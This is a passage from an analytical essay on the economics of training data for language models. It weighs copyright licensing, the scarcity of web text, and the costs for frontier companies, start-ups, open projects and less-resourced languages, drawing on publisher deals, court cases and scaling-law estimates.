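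The scaling law supports both the claim that copyrighted text is indispensable as a whole and the claim that each work is worthless individually. Removing one book of 140,000 tokens from the 15 trillion tokens would raise the loss by about a ten-billionth of a nat, while removing everything except openly licensed text would raise it by 0.02 to 0.1 nats. Rights holders therefore have a good reason to form collectives, since an author has almost no leverage alone but a great deal when all authors bargain together. This also weakens Meta's conclusion, because a tiny royalty per work could still add up to a large total.

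The Copyright Alliance replies that owners are not asking developers to license every page on the web, which it accepts may be impractical. It calls instead for voluntary deals over large, well-organised collections, which come with descriptive labels and less risk of a lawsuit. That risk is considerable. Kupferschmid (2026), writing for the same organisation in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, puts the number of copyright cases against AI companies at over 100. In comments to the US government, the Copyright Alliance (2025) described its members as owners and licensors of works, some of whom also develop AI.

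Both sides have money at stake, and each is right about a different kind of text. The deals show that large publishers, forums and academic presses can sell access, and a developer can negotiate with a few hundred of them. The rest of the web has too many owners for that. Longpre and colleagues found 10.1 million sites that appear in all three of the collections they audited. Even if each owner accepted $10 a year, a lawyer's time for each contract would cost far more than the fee. If a court required permission for all of this text, developers would drop most of it from training because of the cost of getting permission, even though many owners would have agreed.

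### Frontier companies

Money is not a major obstacle for the largest developers. Ten deals on the scale of News Corp's would cost about $500 million a year. These developers can also buy and scan books, and they own text that nobody else can get. Several social media firms told *Nature* in 2024 that they train on material from their own platforms.

Data volume is more likely than licensing to limit developers training at the scale of Grok 4. The compute used for that model in 2025 called for about 41 trillion tokens. With compute growing fivefold a year, that requirement would have reached the estimated 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web by the autumn of 2026. Obeying robots.txt would have brought that point forward by only five weeks. After that, a developer has to repeat text, rewrite it, or use its compute for something other than pretraining.

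The forecasters behind the 2028 date did not predict a sudden stop. One of them, Villalobos, told *Nature*, "I don't think anyone is panicking at the large AI companies." He expected machine-written text, specialised data and training repeatedly on the same data to help. Longpre was more worried and strongly suspected that the shortage was already causing problems.

Anthropic is a test of the licensing limit because it developed its models for years without paying a news publisher. Media executives said in August 2026 that the company believed fair use covered publishers' content and had no plans to license it (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). By then OpenAI had signed more than a dozen licensing deals with publishers. Anthropic signed its first just before the US midterm elections in November, licensing polling data from the Associated Press for use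 in answers on election night. Nothing in Ehsan's report suggests that the deal included the agency's archive or any right to train on it.

Progress at Anthropic has meanwhile sped up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

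This finding is strong evidence that neither limit has stopped progress at the frontier. It does not show whether pretraining text is scarce, because it measures the combined effect of compute, research, reinforcement learning and data. Programs can also often check the answers to well-specified tasks, so a company could quickly improve its models on those tasks without new web pages. Isolating the effect of text would require comparing two models that differ only in their pretraining data, and Anthropic has not published such a comparison. Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is redacted.

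### Newcomers

A start-up can download the same public crawls as a frontier company, and its smaller models need less text, so data volume limits it less. The effect of licensing depends on whether courts treat training on public web pages as fair use, which would let the start-up use them for free. Otherwise it would need licences, whose cost has little to do with the size of its models.

Licensing can be expensive for a small developer. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly offered news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year for the right to train on their work. Ten licences in that range would cost $10 million to $50 million a year, while the chip time for Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million. Amazon pays *The New York Times* alone seven to nine times that chip cost each year. The same ten licences would be a minor expense for a company that spends a billion dollars on a training run.

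Critics of mandatory licensing argue that it would slow AI development and entrench the largest firms. Biga, whose policy brief Meta paid for, warns that a universal licensing requirement would give so many owners a veto that nobody could use the available text effectively. Biga estimates that keeping Europe's opt-out system, instead of requiring prior permission, preserves €942 billion of potential extra output by 2035. That figure depends on assuming that prior permission would slow AI development substantially, so it is not evidence for that claim.

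Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns on Techdirt that a Californian bill, A.B. 412, would strengthen the largest AI companies. The bill would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they trained on. Mullin argues that large companies can hire lawyers and compliance teams to do this, while start-ups and independent developers usually cannot. The bill does not require licences, but anyone who has to license works must also find out who owns them, so Mullin's argument applies at least as strongly to licensing.

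The Copyright Alliance dismisses the concern for start-ups as self-serving. It notes that large technology companies have absorbed many young rivals anyway, citing Character.AI, which gave up developing its own language model and made a deal with Google. It adds that licence terms vary and that nobody would expect a start-up to pay as much as a large company.

Charging different buyers different prices would solve much of the problem, and some contracts already do this. The British newspaper publisher Reach charges Amazon according to use. ProRata, a start-up with an AI search engine, promises publishers half of the revenue from answers that draw on their work. More than 500 publications have signed up, but as far as Kelly knows, none of ProRata's publishers has been paid yet. These arrangements cover AI answers, for which a company can count how often it uses an article. Pretraining uses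 each article only once or a few times, so there is no later use to count. Developers could instead pay a share of their revenue for a training licence, but none of the reported deals works this way. People Inc.'s agreement with Meta is a flat fee for as much access as Meta wants.

Contracts could leave newcomers worse off even at a fair price. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* said that OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces, which small buyers could join later more easily if the owners opened them to competitors. Microsoft's marketplace began with its own Copilot assistant as the only customer, but Microsoft has said it wants other companies to buy through it.

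### Open projects that respect rights

A project that publishes its training data has fewer choices than a company with the same budget. It cannot quietly rely on a favourable reading of the law, because any copyright owner can check the dataset. Buying licences helps little, since few publishers would let a buyer put their archive online for anyone to download. Scanned books are no use either, because the *Bartz* ruling does not cover sharing the files.

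How much licensing matters depends almost entirely on the rule the project adopts. Apertus could still train on 15 trillion tokens while honouring opt-outs, and the missing text is predicted to raise its loss by about 0.001. Its developers could have lowered the loss far more with additional chips. If a project uses only openly licensed text, the predicted increase is 20 to 50 times as large. That is comparable to the gain of 0.063 that the Apertus team got from redesigning its model, and it grows with the scale of the project. A developer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs only 34 billion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio and can find them under open licences. A developer of a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 trillion and has to repeat the filtered Common Pile three times, even without overtraining.

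Universities are in a similar position when they want recent or specialised text. "Academics will be most hit by these deals," Longpre told *Nature*, because they cannot match the prices companies pay. A research exception like the European Union's removes the legal obstacle, but paywalls and network blocks still keep researchers from getting the text. California's A.B. 412 would exempt universities and government bodies from its disclosure duty, but not nonprofits or volunteers.

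### Scarce languages and specialist fields

Losing the same share of text does more harm when a developer has less of it. Under the corrected constants, removing half of a developer's 15 trillion tokens raises its model's loss by 0.009. If the developer starts with 100 billion tokens, less than the openly licensed text available in German, removing half raises the loss by 0.057, about six times as much. The second figure exaggerates the harm, because models also learn from text in other languages, but the pattern fits the finding that newspapers helped far more in Norwegian than in English.

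Chinese is a surprising member of this group. It accounts for 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese, according to figures from the tracking firm W3Techs, cited by Stan. If the same share applied to the 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web, 1.3 trillion of them would be Chinese. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, so most of them must come from other languages, from code or from sources outside the open web. Chinese companies still train on as much text as anyone else is known to use, so the shortage is more likely to affect what their models know about Chinese law, history and daily life.

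China has far more writing than is on its open web. Much of it is on WeChat, a messaging service, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which do not share data with outside developers. This barrier has little to do with copyright. Because only the platforms' owners have the text, Chinese writing can be plentiful for them and scarce for their competitors. Chinese publishers have also begun to ban AI training on their work.

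In response, the Chinese government plans to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance and agriculture, as well as for self-driving vehicles and robots. Officials seem more concerned about specialist data than ordinary prose, and the plan would do little to open up the platforms.

In some smaller markets, publishers want to license their text but can't find a buyer. The Danish publishers' body DPCMO took OpenAI to court in February 2026 after, by DPCMO's account, the company declined to negotiate seriously. Indian publishers complained in 2025 that OpenAI had signed partnerships in other countries but none in India. OpenAI may think it needs no licence, or that answering questions about local news for a few million more users doesn't justify the price. Willing sellers help local developers that can afford a licence.

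Specialist text is scarce for a different reason, which is that owners often control much of the best material and buyers have few substitutes. *The Economics of AI Training Data* lists a deal worth $200 million over three years for anonymised patient and genetic data from Tempus, a medical technology company, which is more per year than any news deal in the table above. A developer of a legal or medical assistant can't replace such records with more web pages, and repeating or rewriting its existing data won't supply new cases. It may need only a few billion tokens, or less than a million in the case of Ross, but it has to get them from a particular owner.
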